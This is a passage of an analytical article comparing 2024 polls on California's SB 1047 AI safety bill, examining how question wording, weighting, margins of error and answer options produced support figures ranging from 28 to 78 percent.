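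This is the most informative of AIPI's questions about liability because it made respondents compare liability with an alternative. People who support liability may want it instead of regulation or alongside it. The argument for relying on liability is that a developer knows its own models better than a state office does. If it expects to pay for a disaster, it has a reason to find precautions that work, including ones no regulator has thought of. Lawmakers who write rules early might require the wrong tests. The argument against relying on liability, and for enforcement before harm occurs, is that a payment after a disaster may be too late and too small.

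In the same poll, 80 percent of respondents supported liability for catastrophic harms and 69 percent wanted standards enforced beforehand. At least 49 percent must therefore have wanted both (80 + 69 − 100), and the true share was probably higher. No more than 17 percent wanted liability alone.

The two are often combined. A city can inspect restaurant kitchens and also let poisoned diners sue, and few people would see the lawsuits as a reason to stop the inspections. So a lawmaker could not take the 80 percent as approval for a bill that relied on liability alone. A lawmaker also could not infer from the 69 percent what kind of enforcement people had in mind. An official could enforce a standard before harm by fining a company, asking a court for an order, or refusing permission to release a model. These differ greatly in cost and severity, and SB 1047 contained no licensing requirement.

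The question also made early enforcement sound as if it had no disadvantages, and few people would choose to wait for a catastrophe if preventing it had none. AIPI could have mentioned the risk of penalizing companies over dangers that never appear, or of slowing down useful products. Respondents had read arguments about innovation elsewhere in the survey, but the answer options, as AIPI reported them, don't mention these risks.

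This result is also in some tension with AIPI's overall presentation of the poll. AIPI wrote in its headline that Californians supported a "strong version" of SB 1047, and reported in the press release that 65 percent supported the bill "as currently written". If the main question was the same as in July and late August, it described tests before release and liability after a catastrophe, but not penalties before harm. The 65 percent would then have been supporting something rather like the milder bill that the legislature later passed. The evidence that people wanted the stronger version comes from the additional questions.

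### Whether the wording was fair to Anthropic

Anthropic had sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a letter offering to support SB 1047 if lawmakers amended it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the company wanted to "greatly narrow the scope of pre-harm enforcement" by removing civil penalties for violations that did not result in harm or an imminent risk to public safety. It also wanted to eliminate the Frontier Model Division, the requirement that computing providers check their customers, and references to perjury. The center's lobbying arm was a sponsor of the bill, so this summary comes from the other side of the negotiation, but it is more precise than AIPI's.

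AIPI's version makes Anthropic's position sound more permissive than it was in two ways. AIPI left out that Anthropic would have allowed penalties where there was an imminent risk, before anyone had been hurt. AIPI also wrote "catastrophic harm" where Anthropic had referred to "harm", which suggests that a company could cause a good deal of damage before the law applied.

Contrasting that position with enforcing "safety standards" was also somewhat misleading. Even with limited penalties, a developer would still have had a legal duty to take precautions, and a court could have considered any failure to do so after an accident. The disagreement was mainly about whether the state should be able to fine a company for a lapse that had not yet hurt or immediately endangered anyone.

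AIPI was right that this disagreement was important. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* calls the resulting amendment the most significant one. Although the article was meant to correct misunderstandings of the bill, it slightly overstates the amendment's effect. It says the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, but the final text still let the Attorney General request a court order over a violation.

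On the other proposed changes, AIPI reported smaller or similar majorities against weakening the bill:

- Sixty-nine percent wanted broad whistleblower protections that covered contractors and any safety concern, and 17 percent wanted narrower ones.
- Fifty-five percent thought the bill was good policy as it was, and 23 percent wanted it less strict.
- Fifty-one percent thought companies should not be able to redact their public safety protocols, and 25 percent thought they should.

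The question about strictness set a "safety first approach" against the worry that the bill might have a chilling effect on innovation. These answers left little room for people who put safety first but also wanted a particular provision changed. The redaction question had the closest result of the three, and AIPI's respondents were stricter on it than the final bill, which let developers remove sensitive information.

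Colson concluded that voters rejected the changes AI companies wanted, including "removing pre-harm liability". On August 15, ten days after the poll ended, Wiener agreed to much of what Anthropic had asked for. The following week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported.

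A fairer question would have kept the safety duties the same in both options and asked whether the state should be able to fine a developer for any violation, or only for one that had caused harm or created an imminent danger. Given AIPI's 52-point gap, the first option might well have won anyway, but probably by less, because the second would no longer have seemed to mean waiting for a catastrophe.

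## The California Chamber of Commerce poll of August 2024

A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business campaign against SB 1047, found that 28 percent of likely California voters supported the bill, 46 percent opposed it and 26 percent were neutral. AIPI had finished a poll on the same draft four days before this one began and found 65 percent support. The Chamber's respondents read a very different and partly wrong description of the bill.

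### The five questions

Bold Decision, a polling firm, surveyed 1,005 people online from August 9 to August 12, 2024. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a memo by one of the firm's partners, reported the results without naming a client. The Chamber circulated the poll and defended its wording, however, and Adam Rosenblatt was its regular pollster. By that November he had run its annual voter survey for ten years in a row, according to Bold Decision's *10th Annual CalChamber Survey Explores CA Voter Pessimism* (2024). (CalChamber is the Chamber's short name for itself.)

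The published questions came in this order, with results in percent:

1. How much respondents had recently heard about AI: a lot 42, some 45, just a little 12, nothing 2.
2. Their view of AI: positive 33, negative 26, neutral 37, not sure 4.
3. How important it was for California to lead the AI industry: very 42, somewhat 38, only a little 10, not at all 10.
4. Their view of "a proposal like SB 1047": strongly support 11, somewhat support 18, neutral 26, somewhat oppose 25, strongly oppose 21.
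5. Where policies for safe and responsible AI development are best addressed: federal level 51, state level 25, not sure 24.

Sampling chance can't explain the opponents' lead on the fourth question. For two answers to the same question, with shares *a* and *b* in a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error on the gap between them is

1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*).

For shares of 46% and 28%, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, and the gap was 18. The poll's overall margin of 3.09 points is what the usual formula gives for a random sample of 1,005. The memo has no information on weighting or how the firm found its respondents, so this figure doesn't show that the poll was more precise than AIPI's, which reported wider margins for samples of about the same size. The memo also has no results by party.

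### The statement before the bill question

The third question opened with praise for the AI industry. Respondents read that California had long been a global leader in innovation and that many people believed AI would benefit everyday consumers. They also read that, according to unnamed experts, AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs in five years.

The jobs figure is hard to believe. The entire tech sector supported 4.2 million jobs, or 20 percent of all jobs in the state, according to *Tech Sector Shaping CA Economy* (2024), a report from the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a Chamber affiliate. That implies a total of about 21 million jobs, so AI would have had to increase employment in California by more than half in five years. The investment figure is more plausible. At $80 billion a year, it is about three times the $27.4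 billion that Bay Area AI startups received in 2023, according to an Encina Advisors analysis that the Chamber publicized in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes*. Spending by established companies could account for some of the difference.

The statement probably affected answers to the next question. Eighty percent of respondents said it was very or somewhat important for California to lead in AI. They then read that SB 1047 might drive AI companies and jobs out of the state, so supporting the bill would have seemed to contradict their previous answer. Bold Decision could have measured this effect by asking half the sample about the bill first, but the memo reports no such test.

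Rosenblatt also claimed more in his summary than the answers supported. He wrote that voters "recognize the rich history of the state and Silicon Valley", which the question had just described to them. He reported "great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five questions was about that. He described voters as generally positive about AI, although more were neutral than positive.

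### The new agency

The question about the bill began with the statement that SB 1047 would create a state regulatory agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The bill did include a new agency at the time. The July 3 draft in the California Legislature's records still contained the Frontier Model Division, whose duties would have included updating the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law.

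But the question exaggerated the agency's power. Developers had to "consider" the division's guidance but did not need its permission to train or release a model. The question also referred to AI models in general, but the draft covered only the largest.

On August 15, three days after the survey ended, Wiener agreed to remove the division. This part of the description was therefore out of date when the Chamber circulated the results before the Assembly's vote.

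### Fines on small startups

Respondents next read that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" under the law. Fines of that size were realistic, but small startups were very unlikely to owe them. The July draft capped penalties at 10 percent of the computing cost of training for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. The table applies these caps to newly trained models, assuming that those above the $100 million threshold also exceeded the threshold for the number of computing operations used in training.

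| Computing cost of training | Covered by the bill | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | No | None | None |
| Just over $100 million | Yes | About $10 million | About $30 million |
| $200 million | Yes | $20 million | $60 million |
| $500 million | Yes | $50 million | $150 million |

If "tens of millions" means at least $20 million, a developer would have had to spend at least $200 million on computing for a single model to face a penalty that large for a first violation. Any developer of a covered model could have faced one that large for a second violation. Fortune (2024) reported that no existing model had cost even $100 million as of July.

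Fine-tuning could have brought somewhat smaller companies under the bill. Under the July draft, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer, regardless of cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and the maximum penalties would be $3 million and $9 million. They would be higher if a court also counted the cost of training the original model. A company that spends $30 million on one round of fine-tuning isn't small in the ordinary sense, though it could be a well-funded startup.

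Operators of large computing clusters could also have faced penalties. The draft defined a cluster as one with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which required tens of thousands of the best AI chips in 2024.

The Chamber had described the penalties more carefully in an April article. CalChamber (2024) quoted an earlier version of the formula and warned that the sum "could amount to many millions" because covered models took significant resources to train. It did not claim that small startups would pay.

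The Chamber also had a more plausible argument about startups. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which it and other opponents sent to legislators on August 23, warned that startups could "lose the possibility of building on the latest, more capable AI models". Large developers worried about liability might stop releasing models that other companies can download and adapt, which would hurt startups that depend on them. The poll question presented this indirect risk as a direct fine. The law firm Morgan Lewis, which had no evident stake in the dispute, judged in *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) that the requirements were "less likely to impact AI startups, at least in the near term".

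### Orders from officials and companies leaving the state

According to the question, companies would pay these fines "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats". The July draft gave officials no general power to issue such orders. The draft itself listed developers' duties, and only a court could impose a penalty for neglecting them.

The question ended with the claim that burdensome rules could lead companies to move away, "taking investment and jobs away from California". A report by Encina Advisors gave this claim some support, concluding that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave. But a company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still have been subject to the law unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Researchers at leading AI companies told Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing in The American Prospect, that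 they did not believe companies would change their behavior to avoid the bill, and one called the idea "complete nonsense". These researchers did not necessarily decide where their companies invested, and the bill could have discouraged some investment without causing companies to leave in large numbers.

AIPI's respondents also read that the bill might drive companies out of California, but alongside the supporters' case. The Chamber's question included no argument for the bill.

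### Liability and catastrophic harm

On the day the survey began, CalChamber (2024) published an article criticizing SB 1047 for focusing "almost exclusively on developer liability". The poll question did not mention liability for harm. It also left out catastrophic harm and safety testing, and the only payments it described were fines for disobeying officials.

So neither the 46 percent who opposed the bill nor the 28 percent who favored it were giving a view on liability for catastrophes. A voter who thought AI companies should pay for a disaster caused by their carelessness could easily have opposed the law described in the question, because it appeared to punish small companies for something else.

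The Chamber had arguments about liability that a poll could have tested. In its April article, it argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer can't foresee every use of its model. In the floor alert, it compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous product with their engines, and holding them "automatically liable" if someone did. The comparison exaggerates, because SB 1047 didn't impose strict liability or require such a guarantee. But people can reasonably disagree about how far a company should be responsible for what criminals do with its product, and a poll question about that would have been informative.

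The Chamber could also have accurately argued that the July draft still allowed fines when a model had never hurt anyone. Many voters might have thought such fines unfair.

### The dispute over the wording

The poll first reached a wide audience through Politico's California newsletter on August 28. *Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) reported that a plurality opposed the bill after hearing that it could push investment and jobs out of the state. That description was a fair warning about the question, but it omitted the question's references to startups and fines. The Chamber had not yet published the full results. Lovely obtained them and printed the whole question, and the Chamber posted the results later that day.

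Wiener called it the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen and said, "It describes a made-up bill no one is authoring." Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". Both were campaigning for the bill, but the unaffiliated Democratic strategist who had preferred AIPI's question also thought the Chamber's was "really badly biased".

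Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted its financial penalties. This is a reasonable defense of mentioning a new agency and large penalties, since both were in the July draft, so Wiener's "made-up bill" goes a little too far. But the draft doesn't support the rest of the question. It mentions startups only once, in a passage about making AI innovation and computing power accessible to them, and it doesn't contain the "orders from state bureaucrats" or the prediction that companies would leave.

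Olle and the strategist both pointed out that even this question did not produce majority opposition. That is partly because a quarter of respondents chose the neutral option. Among those who took a side, 62 percent were opposed.

### Federal or state policy

The last question is the fairest of the poll's policy questions because it describes federal and state policy in equally plain terms. Respondents preferred federal policy by two to one, which matched the Chamber's position that AI safety was a matter for the federal government.

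The result is still weak evidence that Californians oppose a state law. Respondents had just read a hostile description of one, which may have put them off state policy in general. They could not answer "both", and the question did not cover what California should do if Congress failed to act. Someone can prefer a national law and still want a state law in the meantime. Rosenblatt's heading, that Californians want AI policy set by the federal government and "not California", therefore overstates the result. In AIPI's July poll, 57 percent wanted California to lead on regulating AI.

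### A test of the opponents' message

The poll shows likely voters' responses after they heard only the opponents' case, presented with some false claims. Campaigns can legitimately use such tests. This one could show the Chamber that few voters favored the bill after hearing a message about startups, fines and lost jobs, and could show supporters which claims they needed to rebut.

Even as a test of a message, the survey was limited. Bold Decision's published questions don't include one on the bill before the description, so there is no baseline for measuring a change in opinion. The effects of the individual claims also can't be separated. Removing the false claim about small startups would have eliminated much of the opposition if that claim was what turned people against the bill, but little of it if the prospect of losing jobs was the reason. The firm could have tested this by omitting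 a different claim for each part of the sample.

No other opponent of SB 1047 appears to have published its own poll on the bill. The Chamber's next annual survey, *The People's Voice* (2025), interviewed 1,014 voters in November 2024, more than a month after the veto.

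## The September 2024 poll written jointly by a supporter and an opponent

Two weeks before the veto, AIPI polled Californians on SB 1047 again, this time using questions that its director, Daniel Colson, wrote with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill. Sixty-two percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Supporters' lead was much smaller on later questions that gave fuller arguments and named prominent people on each side. None of the questions AIPI reported was about liability for catastrophic harm.

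### The authors and the survey

Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University, and wrote a newsletter on AI policy. He really opposed SB 1047, and writing the poll with a token opponent would have defeated its purpose. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast recorded after the veto by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recalled an article they had written together in June, which argued that rules like the bill's were a matter for Congress. A year later, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described Ball as a "prominent SB 1047 critic" who had recently left a job as a White House adviser on AI.

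AIPI presented the joint poll as an answer to criticism of the earlier surveys that had found wide support for the bill. Groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or run all of those surveys, and opponents dismissed them as biased, according to an October 2024 opinion article in The Guardian. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which took the supporters' side, instead described the poll as the supporters' response to the Chamber's survey. Both explanations may be true, since the argument over the Chamber's question in late August had drawn attention to the wording of polls on the bill.

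Colson and Ball wrote the questions together. AIPI's press release does not explain how they settled disagreements, or whether either had to accept a phrase he disliked.

The survey reached 1,018 likely California voters through online panels on September 13 and 14. AIPI reported a margin of error of 3.5 points, which implies an effective sample of (0.98/0.035)², or 784 people, by the formula used earlier for its summer polls. That is about twice the effective size of the July and early August samples.

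### The wording of the main question

The main question listed more of the bill's burdens than AIPI's July question had. Respondents read that the bill would require developers of large AI models to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. It would also create a state board "to regulate these AI models" and let the Attorney General bring civil actions. The phrase about the board was somewhat unfair to the bill, because the board would have supervised a state agency's work, while the Attorney General would have enforced the law against developers. The description also left out the $100 million cost threshold, so respondents could not tell that most startups were exempt.

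In July, AIPI had attributed to opponents a list of complaints about red tape, companies leaving California, harm to small and open-source developers, and "fear mongering". The joint question narrowed their case to open-source AI, which in this debate means models whose weights anyone can download and modify. In the new wording, opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. The supporters' case was still about cyberattacks, biological weapons and the need for precautions. The opponents' case took 37 words and the supporters' took 39.

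Ball believed this argument. On the podcast, he said he could not see how the bill would be compatible with open-source versions of much more capable models, because a company that gives away its weights cannot monitor how people use them. But it may not have been the argument most likely to persuade voters, since someone who has never heard of open-source AI can still picture a biological weapon. The Chamber had chosen lost jobs and fines on startups for its own question, and a campaign has more reason than a scholar to choose arguments for their persuasiveness.

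The poll presented opponents' arguments first and supporters' last, the reverse of the July order. If people give extra weight to whatever they read last, this order helped the bill a little. AIPI could have removed the problem by reversing the order for half the sample, but its press release doesn't mention doing so.

### The results

The table follows the order of AIPI's press release. The "neither" column is 100 minus the two sides' percentages, and the last column excludes that group.

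| Question | Bill's side or first option (%) | Opponents or second option (%) | Neither (%) | Lead (points) | First option among those choosing a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose SB 1047 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 37 | 71 |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, after fuller arguments | 54 | 28 | 18 | 26 | 66 |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, after names of backers and critics | 48 | 33 | 19 | 15 | 59 |
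| Worry more about misuse or about concentrated power | 54 | 31 | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| California leads if Congress is inactive, or only the federal government acts | 47 | 34 | 19 | 13 | 58 |

With an effective sample of 784, the margin of error on each lead is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. On the main question, 68 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans supported the bill.

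The fuller arguments against the bill were that it could concentrate power, that AI laws should focus on current harms, and that long-term risks should be handled at the national level. The next question also named supporters and critics of the bill. The supporters listed included most of the legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the state branch of a large service workers' union. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House; London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco; and academic groups, startups and investors.

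### Why the lead shrank

Supporters' lead fell from 37 points on the main question to 26 after the fuller arguments and 15 after the names. Even if these results had come from separate polls, the margin of error on the difference between two of the leads would be about √(6² + 6²), or 8.5 points, so each 11-point fall is probably real. But the questions measured different things, so it is harder to say what the falls represent.

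Only the main question asked whether people supported the bill. The other two asked whose arguments they agreed with more, and a person can accept an opponent's argument and still want the bill. For example, someone might agree with the critics that lawmakers should deal with scams and deepfakes first but still prefer SB 1047 to no law. The 22-point fall therefore doesn't mean that support for the bill would have dropped by that much. Repeating the main question at the end would have measured any change in support.

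A comparison with the July poll suggests that the change in question type doesn't fully explain the smaller lead. Respondents in July also answered questions about the bill and then about the two sides' arguments, and supporters led by 39 points on the bill and 41 on the arguments. In the joint poll, their lead was 11 points smaller on the arguments than on the bill. The share agreeing more with opponents was 16 percent in both July and early August, but 28 percent in September. That difference is well outside the margin of error, and it is the clearest sign that having an opponent write the opponents' case made it more persuasive. However, Pelosi and other well-known Democrats had also come out against the bill by then, and some respondents may have heard about it.

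The names seem to have affected Democrats most. Among them, the lead for the supporters' side fell from 37 points (61 to 24) to 18 (50 to 32), while among Republicans it fell only from 11 points (46 to 35) to 9 (47 to 38). Respondents may have been following political figures they liked, since the best-known critics on the list were Democrats and Musk, the best-known supporter, was campaigning for Donald Trump. But party results are less precise than overall ones, and the question that added the names also changed the arguments, with opponents now warning about vague language and burdens on startups. The effect of the names alone is therefore unknown.

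The choice of names may also have favored the opponents. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, as Astral Codex Ten noted, but AIPI's summary of the question mentions none of them. In the sponsors' May poll, two thirds of California voters did not trust AI companies to focus adequately on safety. Voters might also have been less convinced that the bill would concentrate power in the industry if they had known that some of the industry's most powerful companies opposed it.

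AIPI described support as "strong across party lines" even on the question with names, where it was 50 percent among Democrats and below half among Republicans and independents. It would have been accurate to say that supporters outnumbered opponents in all three groups. If every change in the answers reflected a change of mind about the bill, the poll would still show more Californians for it than against it, but no longer a majority in favor.

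### Misuse, concentrated power and Congress

The last two questions in the table were not about SB 1047 itself. On one, 54 percent of respondents worried more about bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31 percent worried more about power concentrated in large technology companies and closed models. This question tested the values behind the open-source argument, but it is a weak guide to opinion on the bill because someone who fears large technology companies could support a law aimed at them. It also did not cover whether the developer should pay along with the criminal when a bad actor uses a model.

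In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 percent wanted only the federal government to regulate AI, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. The Chamber's survey had found a two-to-one preference for federal policy, but Rosenblatt had not asked what should happen if Congress did nothing. Ball told the podcast that he would prefer federal rules but thought parts of SB 1047, such as audits of safety plans and whistleblower protections, might be worth passing separately at either level.

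### "Civil actions for violations"

The only legal consequence mentioned in the main question was that the bill would "authorize the Attorney General to bring civil actions for violations". A civil action is a non-criminal lawsuit, which can seek money or a court order. Unlike AIPI's summer question, the main question did not mention liability for catastrophic harm or include a condition about precautions.

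The new phrase was accurate, since the final bill let the Attorney General sue over a violation. But it suggests that a company would be in trouble for breaking rules even if no one was hurt. In the earlier blackout example, a respondent could easily conclude that the state would sue a developer for skipping its safety tests. The question did not indicate that the developer might have to pay for $600 million of damage. Most respondents may have been thinking of fines, even though the final text allowed penalties against developers only when a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

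Ball's objections to the bill's liability rules would have made good poll questions. He pointed out on the podcast that nobody yet knew what "reasonable care" would mean for rapidly advancing models, or when a model would have "materially enabled" a harm. He also criticized earlier drafts under which a developer could face significant liability for a small procedural violation. None of these objections appears in AIPI's account of the questions. The poll is therefore decent evidence that Californians would let the state enforce safety rules against AI developers, but almost no evidence of whether they think developers should pay for catastrophes.

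Some supporters used the joint poll as if it covered both. The article in The Guardian described liability for catastrophes as the core of SB 1047, citing at least 80 percent support in August, and then cited the joint poll's 62 percent to answer the charge of bias. But the joint poll could answer that charge only for the questions it included. The article also stated that support in statewide polls had risen over time, although AIPI's figure fell from 70 percent in late August to 62 percent in the joint poll, which used different wording.

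### Reception

Supporters mostly repeated the result that was best for them. AIPI announced in its headline that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it, the ratio from the main question. The ratio was 1.9 after the fuller arguments and 1.5 after the names. Astral Codex Ten reported the 62 and 25 percent figures and called the poll an "adversarial collaboration", a term for research designed jointly by people who disagree. In its fullest form, the two sides also agree in advance on what each possible result would mean and publish their interpretations together. Colson and Ball wrote the questions together, but AIPI issued the press release, which contains no comment from Ball on the results.

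Ball does not appear to have published his own account of the poll, and neither side seems to have attacked its wording. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that the wording was fair, since the veto came two weeks later and left little reason to argue about the poll. Ball's other writing suggests he did not think the public sided with the bill's opponents. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted after the veto, he warned that AI safety advocates might join a broader anti-AI movement, and thought this could be their easiest path "given public sentiment about AI".

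### Joint authorship as a remedy for biased polls

An opponent who helps write a poll has a reason to reject loaded phrases and insist on good arguments for his side. The 62 percent support is therefore better evidence than the similar figures AIPI had obtained by itself. Slanted wording is also unlikely to fully explain the earlier majorities, because most respondents still supported the bill when an opponent had helped write the question.

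The protection depends, however, on which opponent helps write the poll. Ball cared about open-source AI and federal authority. An opponent from the Chamber would probably have insisted on mentioning jobs and companies leaving the state, which the main question left out. A lawyer for a large developer might have wanted a sentence about developers having to pay for a stranger's crime.

Joint authorship also can't give respondents knowledge they lack. People who had never thought about open-source models had to learn about them and judge whether SB 1047 threatened them from a few dozen words. A Deliberative Poll addresses this problem by giving a sample of the public balanced briefing materials and time to discuss them before answering. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United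 States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms. The organizers compared their answers with those of control groups. The method is slow and the samples are small (a random sample of 202 has a margin of error of about 7 points). It also measures what people would think after learning about an issue, which may differ from what voters think when a governor has to decide.

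Agreement on wording also does not affect who takes the survey. AIPI again used English-only web panels, and it does not list age among its weighting factors. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan research organization, finished a statewide survey four days before the joint poll began. According to PPIC's *Californians and Their Government* (2024), that survey used the Ipsos KnowledgePanel, which recruits members by randomly selecting home addresses, and let people answer in English or Spanish. PPIC's margin of error for likely voters was 3.7 points, slightly wider than AIPI's 3.5, but its method was less likely to leave out people who don't join web panels or can't comfortably answer in English.

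## Why measured support ranged from 28 to 78 percent

Question wording explains most of the spread between the polls on SB 1047. The polls also differed in their dates, respondents and answer options, but none of these is enough to explain why the Chamber found 28 percent support a few days after AIPI found 65 percent.

Only one poll in this comparison came from neither side of the debate. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), Cal State Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona asked likely voters about SB 1047 in a September survey that was mostly about the coming elections. USC's news release, *State poll* (2024), reports 56.9 percent support and 14.7 percent opposition. It describes the bill as requiring developers of advanced AI models to adopt safety measures, but does not give the wording of the question.

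All the polls in the table surveyed Californians, except YouGov's national poll. Dashes mark details missing from the published summaries. Where a summary gives only support and opposition, the "neither" figure is the remainder.

| Poll (2024) | Sample | Stated margin (points) | Harms named | Enforcement described | Opposing arguments | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
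| David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, May 18–22 | 800 likely voters | 3.5 | Disrupted financial system, power grid shutdown, biological weapons | "Held accountable" by the Attorney General | None in the published question | 77 | — | — |
| AIPI, July 9 | 1,000 respondents | 5.2 | Catastrophic harm, cyberattacks, biological weapons | Liability for catastrophic harm if precautions were lacking | Yes, with supporters' | 59 | 20 | 22 ("not sure") |
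| AIPI, August 4–5 | 1,000 voters | 4.9 | Catastrophic harm, cyberattacks, biological weapons | Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes, with supporters' | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| The Chamber (Rosenblatt), August 9–12 | 1,005 likely voters | 3.09 | None | Fines on "small startup companies" | Opponents' only | 28 | 46 | 26 ("neutral") |
| AIPI, late August | — | 4.2 | Catastrophic harm | Liability for catastrophic harm if precautions were lacking | Yes, with supporters' | 70 | — | — |
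| Economic Security Project Action (YouGov), September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 3.1 | Same as in May | Same as in May | None | 78 | 12 | 10 ("not sure") |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely voters | 3.5 | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Civil actions by the Attorney General | Yes, with supporters' | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| USC and two state universities, September 12–25 | 1,685 likely voters | 2.4 | — | — | — | 57 | 15 | 28 |

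### Chance and timing

Support in AIPI's early August poll and the Chamber's poll differed by 37 points. The margin of error on that difference is √(4.9² + 3.09²), or 5.8 points, so the gap is more than six times the margin.

A real change of opinion is also very unlikely. The text of the bill stayed the same between the two polls. More than a third of voters would have had to abandon the bill within about a week, and even more would have had to return by late August, when AIPI found 70 percent support. The best-known Democratic critics had also not yet spoken when the Chamber's poll ended on August 12. According to The American Prospect, eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom for a veto on August 15, and Nancy Pelosi followed a day later.

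### Margins with and without weighting

The stated margins in the table are not comparable, because some pollsters allowed for weighting and others apparently did not. YouGov's toplines for Economic Security Project Action show how a margin can include the precision lost to weighting. With the multiplier for 95 percent confidence, the formula is

98 × √((1 + CV²)/*n*),

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. YouGov's weights ran from 0.35 to 3.5, so the answers of some respondents counted ten times as much as those of others. Most weights were close to 1, however, and the CV was only 0.37. The result for 1,136 people is 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 without weighting. (YouGov printed the formula with 100 instead of 98, which would give 3.2.)

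The next table compares each stated margin of error with the margin for a simple random sample of the same size. It includes two other California surveys from the same period, by the Latino Community Foundation and PPIC.

| Survey | Simple random sample | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|
| USC | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| David Binder Research | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The Chamber | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Latino Community Foundation | 3.3 | 3.3 |
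| YouGov | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| AIPI with Ball | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| PPIC, likely voters | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| AIPI, early August | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AIPI, July | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The first four margins match the simple formula. USC and the Latino Community Foundation both weighted their results, so their true margins are probably somewhat wider than stated. The Chamber's may be wider too. Its margin would be 3.8 points if weighting had widened it as much as PPIC's, or 5.2 points if weighting had widened it as much as AIPI's in July. Even at 5.2 points, the margin on the 37-point gap between the Chamber and AIPI would be only about 7 points.

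As PPIC notes, a margin also leaves out the effects of question wording, question order and timing.

### The choice of respondents

Four of the polls surveyed likely voters in California and found 77, 28, 62 and 57 percent support, so the difference between likely voters and other groups can't explain the spread.

An unusually Republican sample would not explain the Chamber's result either. In AIPI's early August poll, 72 percent of Democrats, 62 percent of independents and 57 percent of Republicans supported the bill. A sample of only Republicans would still have shown 57 percent support, about twice the Chamber's figure. Even in July, when Republicans were less favorable, 44 percent of them supported it.

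Web panels can also differ in ways that party does not capture, such as how much their members trust government. AIPI's three summer polls give a rough idea of how much such differences might matter. The polls apparently used the same description, but sampling chance, changes in the panel and real shifts in opinion together produced an 11-point range in support.

The sponsors' two polls used nearly the same description and came out one point apart, although they differed in company, method, population and month. Some of those differences may have canceled out by luck. By contrast, two online polls of Californians taken a few days apart in August used different descriptions and came out 37 points apart.

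### "Neutral" and "not sure"

The Chamber offered a "neutral" option, while AIPI and YouGov offered "not sure". People can choose "neutral" because they see merit on both sides of a bill or because they have no opinion. Some people avoid "not sure" because they don't want to admit doubt. The Chamber's option may therefore have attracted people who would have picked a side in another poll. But even if all of its neutral respondents had supported the bill, support would have been 54 percent, 11 points below AIPI's result.

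Among the other polls, the answer options matter more. Smith (1981) reported in *Nonattitudes*, a review of research on people without real opinions, that offering an explicit "don't know" typically raises the share choosing it by 20 to 25 points. In one experiment, on whether people considered themselves liberal or conservative, that share rose from 4.7 to 22.4 percent. When that many people leave the two main answers, support can fall substantially without anyone becoming an opponent.

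AIPI's July poll showed a similar pattern within a single sample. Fifty-nine percent supported the bill, 52 percent wanted Newsom to sign it, and 47 percent wanted their legislators to vote for it. Across these questions, the share who were not sure rose from 22 to 34 to 38 percent, while opposition went from 20 to 14 to 15 percent. Among respondents who took a side, support was steady at 75, 79 and 76 percent.

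The USC poll found 57 percent support, the lowest of any poll except the Chamber's, but 28 percent of its respondents chose neither side. Among those who did choose a side, 79 percent were in favor, compared with 71 percent in the poll that AIPI wrote with Ball. The same calculation gives 38 percent for the Chamber's poll and 87 percent for YouGov's, so leaving out the undecided hardly narrows the overall range.

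### The description and the arguments

Support varied with the arguments that respondents read. It was 77 and 78 percent in the two polls that published no opposing arguments, between 59 and 70 percent in the four that gave both sides, and 28 percent in the one that gave only the opponents' side.

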